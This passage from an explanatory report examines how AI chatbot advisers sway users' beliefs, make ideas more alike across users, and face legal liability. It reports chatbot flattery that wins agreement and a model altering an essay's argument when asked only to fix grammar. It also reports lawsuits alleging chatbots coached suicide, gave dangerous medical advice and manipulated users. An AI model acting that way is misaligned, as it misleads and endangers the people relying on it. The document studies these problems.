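The 67% figure shows the opposite danger. Those participants gave up a correct answer because they trusted an adviser that had been right four times, and they had good reason to trust it. Even people whose trust is well calibrated will accept some of a reliable adviser's mistakes, so calibration alone cannot protect them from a rare but serious error.

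Conversation added to the adviser's influence. In the third experiment, participants agreed with the adviser on the fifth question 17% of the time when it only stated an answer, and 42% of the time when they discussed it with the adviser. In the first experiment, discussing the fifth question raised participants' confidence from 21% to 76%, while the share of correct answers fell from 51% to 47%.

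### Human advisers, truth and flattery

In Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, 263 American adults got advice from either GPT-5 or another participant, and everyone received feedback. Across all conversations, people ended up agreeing with GPT-5 83% of the time and with human advisers 65% of the time. Trust in the AI was high from the first conversation. Feedback lowered that trust when the AI made mistakes, but there was only weak evidence that a good record raised it further.

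Human advisers won agreement in 65% of final conversations when they were right and 33% when they had to defend a wrong answer. The gap for GPT-5 was smaller, 78% compared with 63%, and could be due to chance (*p* = 0.06). A person who argues for something false may struggle to explain it, which gives the listener a clue that a capable model may be less likely to give.

True answers from the AI advisers were more persuasive than false ones mainly when people were already confident in their own answers. Jones and colleagues estimate the difference at about 17 percentage points for people who were 90% confident, but only about one point for people who were 50% confident. Yet 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

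People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a subject were no better than others at resisting the AI, although people who enjoy effortful thinking were slightly better. AI advisers that flattered people also succeeded more often. This fits the critics' account of sycophancy, but the researchers did not vary flattery at random, so part of the explanation may be that advisers flattered people who were already starting to agree.

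People probably give way less easily when something is at stake than they did in these experiments. Participants earned nothing extra for correct answers, most were students, and all five conversations took place in one sitting.

However, people had similar trouble spotting inaccurate claims in political conversations. In the comparison with expert persuaders, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether people thought the persuader had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. People were better at recognising an attempt to persuade. In Velez and colleagues' openly persuasive conversation, participants rated the chatbot 1.55 SD more likely to be trying to persuade them than a control chatbot, but it still changed their views.

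### Where people find out that advice was wrong

Only some ordinary uses of AI resemble the laboratory condition with immediate, reliable feedback. A programmer can run a line of code, and a pupil can check an equation against the answers in the back of the book. Someone who asks how to stop a tap dripping finds out the same afternoon whether the advice worked.

Feedback on health advice is slower and less reliable. Most ailments clear up whatever the advice, so a patient who follows a chatbot's advice to wait until Monday about a numb hand, and comes to no harm, may just have been lucky. Diet advice can take years to show its effects, and by then many other things have changed.

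Legal problems often end in a clear decision, but it may come months after the advice, too late to correct a mistake. A tenant may also lose for another reason, such as weak evidence, and wrongly blame the advice. Few people face eviction often enough to learn from experience how to judge the advice they get.

Jones and colleagues point out that the outcomes of career and business advice also have mixed causes, and that many historical, political and personal questions never get a decisive answer. A woman who leaves her husband on a chatbot's advice cannot see how her life would have gone if she had stayed. For such questions, the experiments without feedback are the better guide.

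People may also carry their trust in a chatbot from one subject to another. Someone who has seen a chatbot fix his code twenty times has good evidence about its programming, but little about how well it judges chest pain. Jones and colleagues asked similar kinds of questions throughout, so they did not test whether trust spreads like this.

### Short warnings

A warning can give people some protection before they have any feedback. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some participants that models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans then discussed a political question with a model instructed to change their view.

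The warning reduced the change in opinion by an average of 48% (plausible range 37% to 60%). It did not significantly reduce people's general trust in AI. Telling participants which side the model would take made no clear difference.

The headline figure may overstate the warning's effect, because it averages percentage reductions across topics where the model's effect varied widely. The warning reduced the change by about 2 points, and the average change without it was about 8. This suggests a reduction closer to a quarter, which is still useful for a few sentences of text.

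The result fits the British experiment in which people discounted a chatbot once they knew its motive. But warnings have had less effect in other studies. Believers in conspiracy theories changed their minds almost as much when they knew what the AI was meant to do as when they didn't. Jones and colleagues warned participants that the adviser might not always be correct and told them to think critically, yet 89% of those who were unsure and got no feedback still followed the adviser that was never right. Teng and colleagues cite a study in which a warning about a biased writing assistant did not stop it from changing people's attitudes.

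These differences may depend on what people can do with the warning. In politics, someone who knows that the other side has a case can discount a one-sided argument, but someone who knows that an adviser may be wrong about physics cannot tell from that which answer is right. Orchinik and Rand say that their warning may work differently for factual beliefs, which they did not test.

They also did not test whether the warning helps people tell good advice from bad or just makes them harder to persuade. A patient who sees the same warning above correct advice to go to hospital might stay at home. Where possible, a chatbot could instead tell users how to check a particular answer, for example by looking for the court's name on an eviction notice.

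### From instructed persuasion to ordinary use

Some of these findings probably apply to ordinary conversations because they concern how people judge information. Someone who cannot tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones in a debate about housing policy is unlikely to do much better with an answer about a lease. Evidence should also persuade people in ordinary conversations, since ordinary answers contain plenty of factual claims. In the conspiracy experiments, a model instructed to inform was as effective as one instructed to persuade, although it still had to supply counterarguments.

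The size of the effects does not carry over from one setting to another, as the gap between open and covert persuasion in Velez and colleagues' work shows. Even the effect of a direct conversation varies between groups. In a separate test on paid survey participants, a single conversation about basic income changed attitudes by 0.56 SD with one model and 0.82 SD with another, compared with 0.36 SD among the voters in the main experiment.

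DeliberationBench and the history summaries both show that models influence opinion without being told to persuade, but by less than in most experiments where they are told to. Preference training may discourage open argument. Velez and colleagues generated openly persuasive replies to messages from the covert conversations, and a reward model scored them 0.41 SD lower than the covert replies.

In persuasion experiments, researchers usually instruct a model to argue against the participant's view, but by default a model tends to give more reasons for the user's view than against it. These experiments therefore show little about how often AI strengthens a mistaken belief that someone already holds.

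An ordinary model may also abandon its answer when a user objects. The models in Jones and colleagues' experiments were instructed to hold their position. They still gave it up in 8% of the conversations in which they were defending a wrong answer, but almost never when they were defending a correct one. A sycophantic model without such instructions may drop correct advice as readily as wrong advice, and the user would then come away more confident in their mistaken belief.

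## Does shared use make people's ideas more alike?

Most experiments on belief measure how much each person's views change. People can all change their minds and still disagree as much as before, so these experiments provide little evidence about whether views across a population are becoming more alike.

Shared use of AI can make people's wording, ideas or beliefs more alike. Suppose a thousand tenants ask a chatbot to write to their landlords about a broken boiler. The letters may share many phrases even if some tenants want a repair and others a rent cut. If most ask for a rent cut because the chatbot suggested it, their ideas have also become more alike. If they also come to think that landlords should always pay for delays, their beliefs have become more alike too. There is good evidence that AI makes wording more alike. It also tends to make ideas somewhat more alike, depending on how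 people use it, but few studies have measured beliefs.

### How it could happen

A language model favours likely words, and preference training favours the kinds of reply that raters liked. A model asked the same question many times may therefore give a narrower range of answers than that many people would. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, asked for creative explanations of why stars might be vanishing one by one from the night sky. People suggested aliens draining the stars' energy, a passing cloud, and an artist erasing an illusion. Three answers from Alibaba's Qwen3 model all involved dark matter, which was alive in two of them.

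In a separate check, three people sorted answers to two such questions by hypothesis, without knowing where the answers came from. On average, 20 answers that people wrote alone fell into 7.5 groups, while 20 from GPT-5.4 fell into 1.8.

A model's narrow range of answers affects people only if they accept what it suggests. They may reject the first idea, ask for another or rewrite the answer. If they accept it and publish the result, developers may train later models on that text, and those models could then give the same answers even more often.

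### Variety as more people use AI

Nguyen and colleagues recruited 2,250 people to write either hypotheses like these or very short stories around three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". Some worked alone and others with AI. The researchers measured variety as the average difference in meaning between two randomly chosen answers, using software that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers.

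They then worked out how variety changes as the share of people using AI (*x*) grows. Two randomly chosen people both work alone with probability (1 − *x*)² and both use AI with probability *x*². Otherwise, the pair has one of each, with probability 2*x*(1 − *x*). This gives:

diversity = (1 − *x*)² × D(people alone) + *x*² × D(AI users) + 2*x*(1 − *x*) × D(between the groups)

Each D is the average difference between two answers. In this invented example, D is 0.6 between two people who don't use AI, 0.3 between two AI users, and 0.55 between one of each. If a quarter of people use AI, diversity is 0.338 + 0.019 + 0.206, or about 0.56. The last column of the table shows diversity when the two groups differ more from each other.

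| Share using AI | Difference between groups: 0.55 | Difference between groups: 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| A quarter | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Half | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Everyone | 0.30 | 0.30 |

In the middle column, diversity falls by 0.10 as the first half of the population adopts AI and by another 0.20 as the second half does. A small early loss could therefore lead people to underestimate the later one.

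In the last column, early adoption increases diversity. The first few AI users are mostly compared with people who work alone, so diversity rises if AI users differ more from those people than those people differ from one another. Near zero adoption, the rate of change is 2 × [D(between the groups) − D(people alone)]. With these values, diversity peaks at 0.62 when 20% of people use AI and returns to 0.60 at 40%. But this rise may not be much of a gain, because a population can score higher when a fifth of its members all give the same unusual answer.

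The researchers simulated adoption by mixing answers from separate groups. In real life people choose whether to use AI, so the researchers tested the simulation by giving some participants that choice. When half accepted an AI answer to copy, variety was 84% of the level for people working alone, close to the 83% the simulation predicted. The prediction was also close when people could edit an AI draft or take ideas from AI. Average quality was lower than predicted in all three cases, perhaps because people who accept help differ from those who decline it.

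### Who writes the final version

The variety of answers fell fastest when users copied the AI's answer, but copying also saved them the most effort and raised average quality the most.

When the AI supplied ideas and people wrote the final answer, there was little or no loss of variety. If everyone worked this way, hypotheses would be slightly more varied than without AI, and stories slightly less varied. When people supplied the ideas and the AI wrote the answer, variety was lower for both hypotheses and stories. The writer had more influence on variety than the source of the ideas, but the AI's ideas were phrases of three to five words, which left the writer a lot to decide.

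Nguyen and colleagues also tried to make the AI itself more varied. They drew answers from five models instead of one and told the models to adopt randomly chosen personas, such as a fan of crime novels who lives in Washington. The table shows the change in variety as a percentage of the level for people working alone.

| How people used the AI | Hypotheses | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Copied its answer | +44 | +46 |
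| Gave it ideas to write up | +13 | +18 |
| Edited its draft | +4 | +14 |
| Wrote from its ideas | −2 | +8 |

Mixing models and personas helped most when people contributed least. When people copied answers, adding personas to one model accounted for more of the gain than adding the other four models, so a company might get much of the benefit without using its rivals' models. Random personas suit stories better than legal advice, though, because a tenant who asks when he must answer a court summons needs the correct date, and his neighbour should get the same one.

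Using two AI assistants with different roles may also keep people's ideas varied. Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026), in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, analysed essays by 247 people who wrote alone, with either ChatGPT or Claude, or with both. When people used both for argumentative essays, for example, one assistant focused on counterarguments and the other on logic and evidence. The average similarity between writers' ideas, on a scale where 1 means identical, was 0.735 without AI, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two.

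The increase with one assistant was small but statistically significant. The difference between one assistant and two was not quite significant (*p* = 0.065). The pair also had different roles from the single assistant, so it is unclear from the experiment whether the number of assistants or their roles helped. Both arrangements improved the essays, but writers with two assistants more often felt overwhelmed or confused.

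### Shared wording without shared strategies

In studies of creative work, using AI makes people's ideas more alike, but the average effect is small. De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 results from 19 studies and found a significant loss of variety in meaning. A conference paper on the analysis, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an average effect of 0.33 standard deviations. The loss was greater when the task limited the range of sensible ideas. Advice questions usually limit the range too, but the effect on advice could be quite different from the effect on creative work.

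AI use seems to reduce the variety of people's ideas outside laboratories too. PsyPost's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* reports that de Rooij and Biskjaer also found a small reduction in studies of real-world work. Their analysis suggests the effect may continue after people stop using AI.

Evidence from programming contests suggests that shared use does make people's choices more alike. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, studied 61,565 public entries to 285 contests on the website Kaggle between 2019 and mid-2026. Programs that use random numbers often set a "seed", a starting value that makes the results repeatable. Almost any number will do, but many programmers choose 42 because of a joke in a Douglas Adams novel. Among entries that set a seed, the share using 42 rose from about 42% when ChatGPT was released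 to 92% in May 2026.

Burtch then used two measures of how similar the entries to each contest were. One compared the text of the code, such as variable names, and the other used a model to compare what the code was meant to do. The text grew more alike after ChatGPT's release, but the similarity of the approaches did not change significantly. Contestants who had competed before ChatGPT showed the same pattern, so newcomers who rely on AI do not explain it.

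The evidence that strategies stayed varied is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The data are consistent with the average difference between approaches declining as fast as variety in wording did. A second measure, of how many independent directions the entries covered, rules out a decline that large. But contests with more signs of AI use also had slightly more similar approaches, an association about half as strong as the one for wording.

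Burtch suggests that people's choices become more alike when they leave those choices to the model. A programmer may tell an AI assistant which method to use but not which random seed, so methods stay varied while the assistant sets the seed to 42. This account fits an experiment he cites, in which ChatGPT polished students' solutions without narrowing their ideas. Kaggle also rewards contestants for finding something others have missed, whereas a tenant gains nothing from an original reply to an eviction notice.

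If this explanation is right, advice could have a deeper effect than programming help. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to apologise to his sister leaves the decision to it, whereas he would leave it only the wording if he had already decided to apologise.

People who have an AI write for them may also let it change what they argue. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and allowed 55 of them, chosen at random, to use GPT-4o-mini. Those who had the model write much of the text produced essays that were unusually alike, and the share that took no side was 69% higher than among essays written without AI. Those who used the model only to look things up or get advice wrote essays about as varied as the ones written without it.

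Participants decided how heavily to use the model, so people with no firm view may have relied on it more. The researchers classified what the essays argued, not what their writers believed. Heavy users said their essays sounded less like them, but they were about as satisfied with them as everyone else.

Even light editing can change an argument. Abdulhai and colleagues gave three models 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021. The students' own revisions had been small and shifted the essays in many directions, but all three models shifted the essays in much the same direction. One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because the drawbacks were too great. When the researchers asked a Claude model to correct only the grammar, it added that the country was not ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently and "truly reap their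 advantages".

### When AI-shaped text trains the next model

Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, built a mathematical model of people writing repeatedly with AI. Each writer has a preferred style, described by how often they use particular words and constructions, and moves part of the way towards the AI's style. If *c* is the weight a writer gives to the AI's style, the writer ends up at:

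final style = (1 − *c*) × preferred style + *c* × AI's style

When two writers use the same AI and have the same *c*, subtracting one final style from the other cancels out the AI's style. The difference between the writers' styles therefore shrinks to (1 − *c*) times its original size. With *c* = 0.5, their styles end up half as far apart.

Now suppose the developer keeps retraining the AI on what these people write. The AI's style changes, but it is still the same for both writers, so it still cancels out of the difference between them. Both writers settle on different styles than they would have without retraining, but they end up exactly as far apart. This result depends on everyone giving the AI the same weight. In simulations where the weights varied, retraining made variety fall faster and further.

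Personalised AI preserves more variety because it learns partly from its own user. If a share *p* of each update comes from the user's own writing and the rest comes from everyone's, the fraction of the original difference that remains is (1 − *c*) ÷ (1 − *pc*). With *c* = 0.5 and *p* = 2/3, three quarters of the difference remains, compared with half without personalisation. If the AI learns only from its own user, all of the difference remains.

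Writers may also conform more than is good for them as a group. Polishing a cover letter with AI may make it clearer, but if all applicants do this, employers will struggle to tell them apart. Thejaswi and colleagues show that people can choose to conform too much because they ignore what their distinctiveness is worth to others. If nobody values distinctiveness, a common style is useful.

This model covers style, and its simulations use invented data. Personalisation would be a more doubtful way to keep beliefs varied, because an adviser that did so by learning each user's views and repeating them would be close to sycophantic.

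*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) presents a mathematical model of a feedback loop in which people form beliefs using AI while the AI keeps learning from them. In the model, a population can become confident of something false if people trust the AI too much. The paper also examines WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and finds some loss in the variety of concepts around the release of new model versions. The researchers call this partial support. However, people's reasons for using chatbots may also have changed over that period, and a narrower range of concepts in conversations does not show that users hold the same false beliefs.

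### Opinions and values

In the most direct study of values, people's values shifted in the same direction but did not clearly become more alike. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 200 American adults write advice for people facing real dilemmas, such as a man who had to choose between a better job in another city and staying where his partner wanted to live. After each piece of advice, participants answered a questionnaire about their own values.

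Before responding to the second of three dilemmas, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while the other 50 read a fixed AI summary. The researchers had told the chatbots to help people think without recommending anything. Even so, compared with the summary readers, people who talked with a chatbot gave more weight to personal goals, especially achievement and power, relative to social ones such as security and caring for others. The shift was between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations, and its direction was similar for all three chatbots. It had almost disappeared by the third dilemma, which everyone tackled without AI.

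People's ideas can shift in the same direction without becoming more alike. If everyone in a field walks ten steps east, they remain as far apart as before, but if east is the wrong way, their errors are now correlated. Rahman and colleagues did not detect convergence in values or advice, although people's advice did echo their own conversations. With only 50 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest fall in variety. It also had no group without AI for the second dilemma, so it could only compare conversation with reading AI text.

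Results differ between studies of decisions and studies of political opinions. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people with opposite leanings converged. This convergence was at least marginally significant in 10 of the 30 decisions, while in one decision they diverged. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than others. In Hewitt and colleagues' DeliberationBench study, by contrast, talking to AI about policy did not bring opinions closer together.

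These experiments cover one conversation or a few, so they cannot show what years of shared use do to a society. To find out, researchers would have to track how much opinions vary over time in places or groups that adopted AI at different rates. Even then, AI's effect would be hard to separate from that of news, politics and social media.

There is least evidence about people outside the West, who may have the most to lose from a shared adviser. Rahman and colleagues cite many tests in which commercial models' answers most closely matched the values of Western, educated and rich populations. If users everywhere moved towards those values, differences between countries could shrink even while people within each country still disagreed.

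So far, the evidence that shared use makes people more alike comes from their writing. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, gave 118 people in India and the United States writing tasks about their own cultures, with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions moved Indian participants towards Western styles of writing and saved them less effort than they saved the Americans. The experiment measured participants' writing, so the Indian participants may have valued their culture as much as before.

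## Who should answer for an AI adviser's influence?

A doctor has trained for years and has a licence that a medical board can take away. She owes her patients care and confidentiality, and if her advice is negligent, her insurer pays. Therapists and lawyers work under similar rules, and a lawyer must turn away a client whose interests conflict with an existing client's. Teachers usually have a qualification and a head who can dismiss them. An AI adviser can take on all these roles in one evening, with a small-print warning that it makes mistakes.

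The terms of use leave most of the responsibility with the user. Since October 2025, OpenAI's usage policies have barred people from using its services to provide tailored legal or medical advice unless a licensed professional is involved. But the company also promotes ChatGPT as help for people who live far from a hospital or need an answer after the clinic has closed.

There are four main proposals for closing this gap. Lawmakers could treat the adviser as a professional, treat it as a product, require its maker to be loyal to the user, or let adults decide for themselves once they know the risks.

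### Treating the adviser as a professional

Patients and clients cannot easily judge expert advice, so professions test their members before they practise and discipline them afterwards. Experiments suggest that users of AI need similar protection. When people in these experiments got no feedback, they followed an adviser that had always been wrong roughly as readily as one that had always been right.

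In August 2025 Illinois banned companies from offering therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for paperwork but may not let it talk to patients as a therapist, and the state can fine offenders up to $10,000 per violation. Pennsylvania is instead relying on its existing rules about practising medicine. In May 2026 its medical board sued Character.AI over Emilie, a chatbot that presented itself as a "Doctor of Psychiatry", according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report to Virginia's legislature by its technology commission, JCOTS.

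Users lose nothing when a law forbids a chatbot to claim a licence, but they may lose a good deal when it forbids the service itself. Under Illinois law, a company could not offer an app like Therabot, which reduced depression in a randomised trial, directly to the public unless a professional conducted the therapy. ChatGPT can still comfort the same people because OpenAI does not sell it as therapy. The law therefore most restricts the products that are most likely to have clinical evidence behind them.

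A state could license the AI instead. In January 2026 Utah began a trial in which a system from the company Doctronic renews some prescriptions. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, and the company has insured the system against malpractice claims. This arrangement works for a narrow task with a clear right answer. A general licence would be harder to design because an update can change the adviser overnight, and suspending the licence would cut off every user at once.

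*Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) describes a case in which a federal court in Illinois now has to consider whether a chatbot can practise law. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim in January 2024, and a year later asked her lawyer about reopening it. He told her she had signed away that right. The insurer, Nippon Life, alleges that she uploaded her correspondence with the lawyer to ChatGPT and asked whether he had "gaslit" her, and that ChatGPT said he had. She then dismissed her lawyers and filed two lawsuits with more than 60 documents, all of which Nippon says ChatGPT wrote. Nippon is suing OpenAI for interfering with the settlement, helping Dela Torre to abuse the legal process and practising law without a licence.

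OpenAI replies that ChatGPT is a helpful tool that "advances access to justice", but that it predicts words and cannot have the knowledge or intent that some of these legal claims require. The two statements are less contradictory than Kalish thinks, since a law book can also help a litigant without intending anything. Nippon has a better answer. It argues that the defendant is OpenAI, not ChatGPT, and that a company is responsible for the tools it makes.

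The case was still pending in October 2026, and the ruling on practising law may be narrow. Nippon sued under an Illinois statute about unlicensed people practising law, but another Illinois statute, from 1917, bars corporations from providing legal services and looks like a better fit.

Rules against unlicensed lawyers exist mainly to protect clients. An Illinois court wrote in 1841 of guarding them against "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". In this case the client's opponent is invoking these rules. Dela Torre may well have been harmed too, if she spent a year on a claim she could not win. But most poor Americans with serious legal problems get too little help or none, and a strict ban would take chatbots away from them without giving them lawyers.

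### Treating the adviser as a product

The maker of a kettle that scalds people may have to compensate them, even though it never promised them professional care. Under American product liability law, a plaintiff can win by showing that a design was unreasonably dangerous or that the warnings were inadequate, without proving that the company intended harm. This kind of law suits AI advisers in one important respect, because the company that chose the design can correct it for everyone.

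The first major test was Garcia v. Character Technologies. Sewell Setzer, aged 14, died by suicide after growing attached to a Character.AI chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google in October 2024. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of her claims to proceed. Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* explains that Conway treated the app as a product for claims about defects, such as missing age checks, but not for claims about the "ideas or expressions" within it.

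Conway had decided only that the claims could succeed if Garcia proved her allegations. In January 2026, before any jury had considered whether the chatbot caused the death, Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle this case and several others. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies did not disclose the terms and that the filings contain no admission of liability. The court then dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case, according to *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (JURIST, 2026).

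Goldman, a law professor, calls the distinction between an app's design and its words "illusory". The two are hard to separate when, for example, a companion app tells a departing user that it has one more thing to say. The message is expression, but training or instructing the app to send such messages is a design choice. Goldman also argued that the US constitution forbids compulsory age checks online. A month after the ruling, the Supreme Court weakened that argument by upholding a Texas law that requires such checks on pornographic websites.

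Most of the suits against OpenAI are at an earlier stage. In February 2026 a San Francisco court agreed to manage twelve of them together, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The California Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists Raine v. OpenAI among them. Adam Raine's parents say that ChatGPT acted as the 16-year-old's "suicide coach", while OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that the judge appointed lead lawyers for the plaintiffs in August.

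A separate federal case concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself. In April, the judge refused to dismiss or pause it because the state cases would not settle all its claims, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

Two suits concern medical advice. In Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a pastor alleges that ChatGPT gave him dangerous advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he delayed getting care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs. He is apparently the man who says ChatGPT "manipulated me" in a video accompanying CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* In Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule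 for reducing the medicine that was keeping her alive.

| Suit | Main allegation | Decisions reported |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | A companion app contributed to a boy's suicide | Most claims could proceed; the parties then settled |
| Raine v. OpenAI | ChatGPT coached a boy towards suicide | Procedural only |
| Florida pastor v. OpenAI | Medical advice delayed urgent care | None |
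| Nippon Life v. OpenAI | ChatGPT practised law and helped a user abuse the courts | None by 9 October 2026 |

Regulators can also check a product before it hurts anyone. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat illness. When OpenAI launched its health service, it said the service was not intended to do either. The FDA's test therefore depends heavily on what a company claims, but people ask ChatGPT about health regardless of those claims. In January 2026 the FDA loosened its guidance on wellness products and on software that advises clinicians.

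Product liability could also make advisers too cautious. A company may have to pay when its chatbot wrongly reassures someone, but it isn't rewarded when the chatbot's advice gets someone to hospital in time. The company's safest option is to have the chatbot tell everyone to see a doctor, which does little for people who can't afford one.

Lawsuits may also reduce the number of AI advisers. Conway let Garcia argue that Google had supplied a component of a defective product, partly because the model behind Character.AI began at Google. Goldman fears that this reasoning could make any developer liable for whatever other companies build on its model. Developers might then stop sharing their models, leaving people with fewer independent sources of advice.

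### A duty of loyalty

Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, proposed a different basis for responsibility in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016). A fiduciary is someone who must by law act in another person's interest, as a lawyer must for a client. Clients have to reveal private facts to experts whose work they cannot check, and Balkin argued that users of some online services are in a similar position. He was writing mainly about personal data, but his argument fits AI advisers even better than social networks, because people confide in an adviser to get advice.

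A duty of loyalty would clearly rule out some conduct. A companion that makes a user feel guilty for leaving, or a chatbot that sends tenants to whichever law firm paid for the referral, serves the company rather than the user. Sycophancy is harder to judge. A man who wants to hear that he was right to shout at his sister gets what he asked for, and a loyal adviser would have to weigh that wish against what he may think next month. Doctors face the same problem, but they can look to a professional standard of care, and no one has written such a standard for advice about family quarrels.

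Lina Khan and David Pozen raised the main objection to a duty of loyalty in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). A company's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, and if its profits depend on holding users' attention, it can't be loyal to both shareholders and users. Doctors who charge for each visit also have a conflict of interest, but they can lose their licence for putting money before patients. A duty of loyalty for AI companies would need a similarly serious penalty.

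Legislators have mostly banned particular kinds of disloyalty to users. Since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Fines can reach 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. A chatbot that pressed a lonely user into emptying his savings might break this rule, but a slight slant in millions of answers probably would not. It is unclear whether flattery counts as purposeful if a model learned it from the preferences of people who rated its answers.

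China's internet regulator proposed more detailed duties in December 2025, in draft rules on AI services that imitate human personality and offer emotional interaction. The draft would bar companies from designing these services to replace users' social lives or make users dependent. Companies would have to remind people to take a break after two hours, watch for signs of dependence, and have a person take over the conversation if a user spoke of suicide. But companies can only watch for dependence by analysing users' most private conversations, so this protection also increases surveillance.

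### Leaving the choice to informed adults

Adults are free to buy bad medical books and ignore their doctors. They also know things about their own lives that a regulator does not, such as how long they would have to wait for an appointment. If an imperfect chatbot is the best help they can get, a rule that takes it away makes them worse off. Such rules would most burden people with few alternatives, such as uninsured Americans who want help with their mental health.

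In the United States this view has some constitutional support. Conway was "not prepared" at that stage of the Garcia case to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. But she did let Character Technologies rely on its users' right to receive that output, according to a report on Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment website. FIRE, a free-speech group, complains in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that she gave the constitutional issues only a "cursory analysis". Goldman also thinks the output is plainly speech, but he is uneasy about celebrating a listener's rights when the listener was allegedly addicted and used what he received to harm himself.

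Users could make a better-informed choice if they knew how often an AI adviser gets questions like theirs wrong, but most of the new laws require companies to tell them something less useful. New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, requires companies to remind users that they are not talking to a person. California's, in force since January 2026, requires such reminders for minors, and a prompt every three hours to take a break. Few adults who ask ChatGPT about chest pain think a doctor is answering. Knowing the source doesn't protect them much either, since flattery affected people in Cheng and colleagues' experiment just as strongly when they knew it came from AI.

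As a compromise, JCOTS suggests that chatbots start with limited sycophancy and no romantic features, and let adults with an account change the settings. This respects people's choices, but most regular users in the Oxford survey had kept the default tone, so whoever picks the defaults would probably be deciding for most people. The argument from adult choice also doesn't apply to children.

### Companions and general-purpose chatbots

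Many of the new American laws deal specifically with AI companions. New York's requires companies to make reasonable efforts to detect and respond to users' suicidal thoughts. California's requires a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and bans sexually explicit material for users the company knows to be minors. In the months of 2026 before August, American states considered about 100 chatbot bills and enacted 16, several of them modelled on California's.

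JCOTS argues that companions and general-purpose chatbots cannot sensibly be regulated separately. In a survey of British teenagers, 79% had used an AI companion, and ChatGPT was the favourite. Among American teenagers, 59% used ChatGPT and 9% used Character.AI. Both types of product run on language models, and both can flatter users or prolong conversations. People also move from one use to the other. In a six-month study the report cites, conversations that began with a task often became more intimate. Serious cases, such as the Garcia and Raine suits, have involved both types of chatbot.

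Virginia's two chatbot bills of 2026 show how hard it is to define which chatbots a law should cover. The House bill covered chatbots that remember a user, ask unprompted questions and sustain a personal dialogue, which could describe ChatGPT with its memory switched on. The Senate bill covered nearly all chatbots, but only if the operator had at least 500,000 monthly users, so it would have exempted a small companion app with few safeguards. The legislature passed neither bill and sent both for study.

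There is evidence on the other side, some of it in the same report. When researchers posed as teenagers in a health crisis, general-purpose chatbots responded appropriately more than 80% of the time, while companion chatbots did so only 22% of the time. Products marketed as companions may therefore need closer inspection, even if the same basic duties apply to every chatbot. JCOTS would exempt products that are proven to be low-risk or that cannot remember users or hold long conversations. This seems better than exempting whole uses, such as customer service, because the exemption would depend on what the chatbot can do.

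Enforcement may matter more than definitions. JCOTS warns that state laws use vague terms such as "reasonable efforts", that their exemptions may cover mainstream chatbots, and that the officials enforcing them are often understaffed. Congress had passed no chatbot law by August 2026, although the House had approved a bill requiring crisis resources and break reminders for minors.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law, opened an inquiry in September 2025 and ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit harm to children. Such an inquiry can lead to a report or enforcement, but it imposes no duties by itself. The Virginia report lists the orders but no findings.

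### How should an adviser to millions answer?

Until the law is settled, AI companies largely write their own rules of conduct. The hardest part is deciding how a system should respond when very many users ask about an issue on which reasonable people disagree, such as whether to cap rents. It could stay neutral, give its own view or help each user reason through the question.

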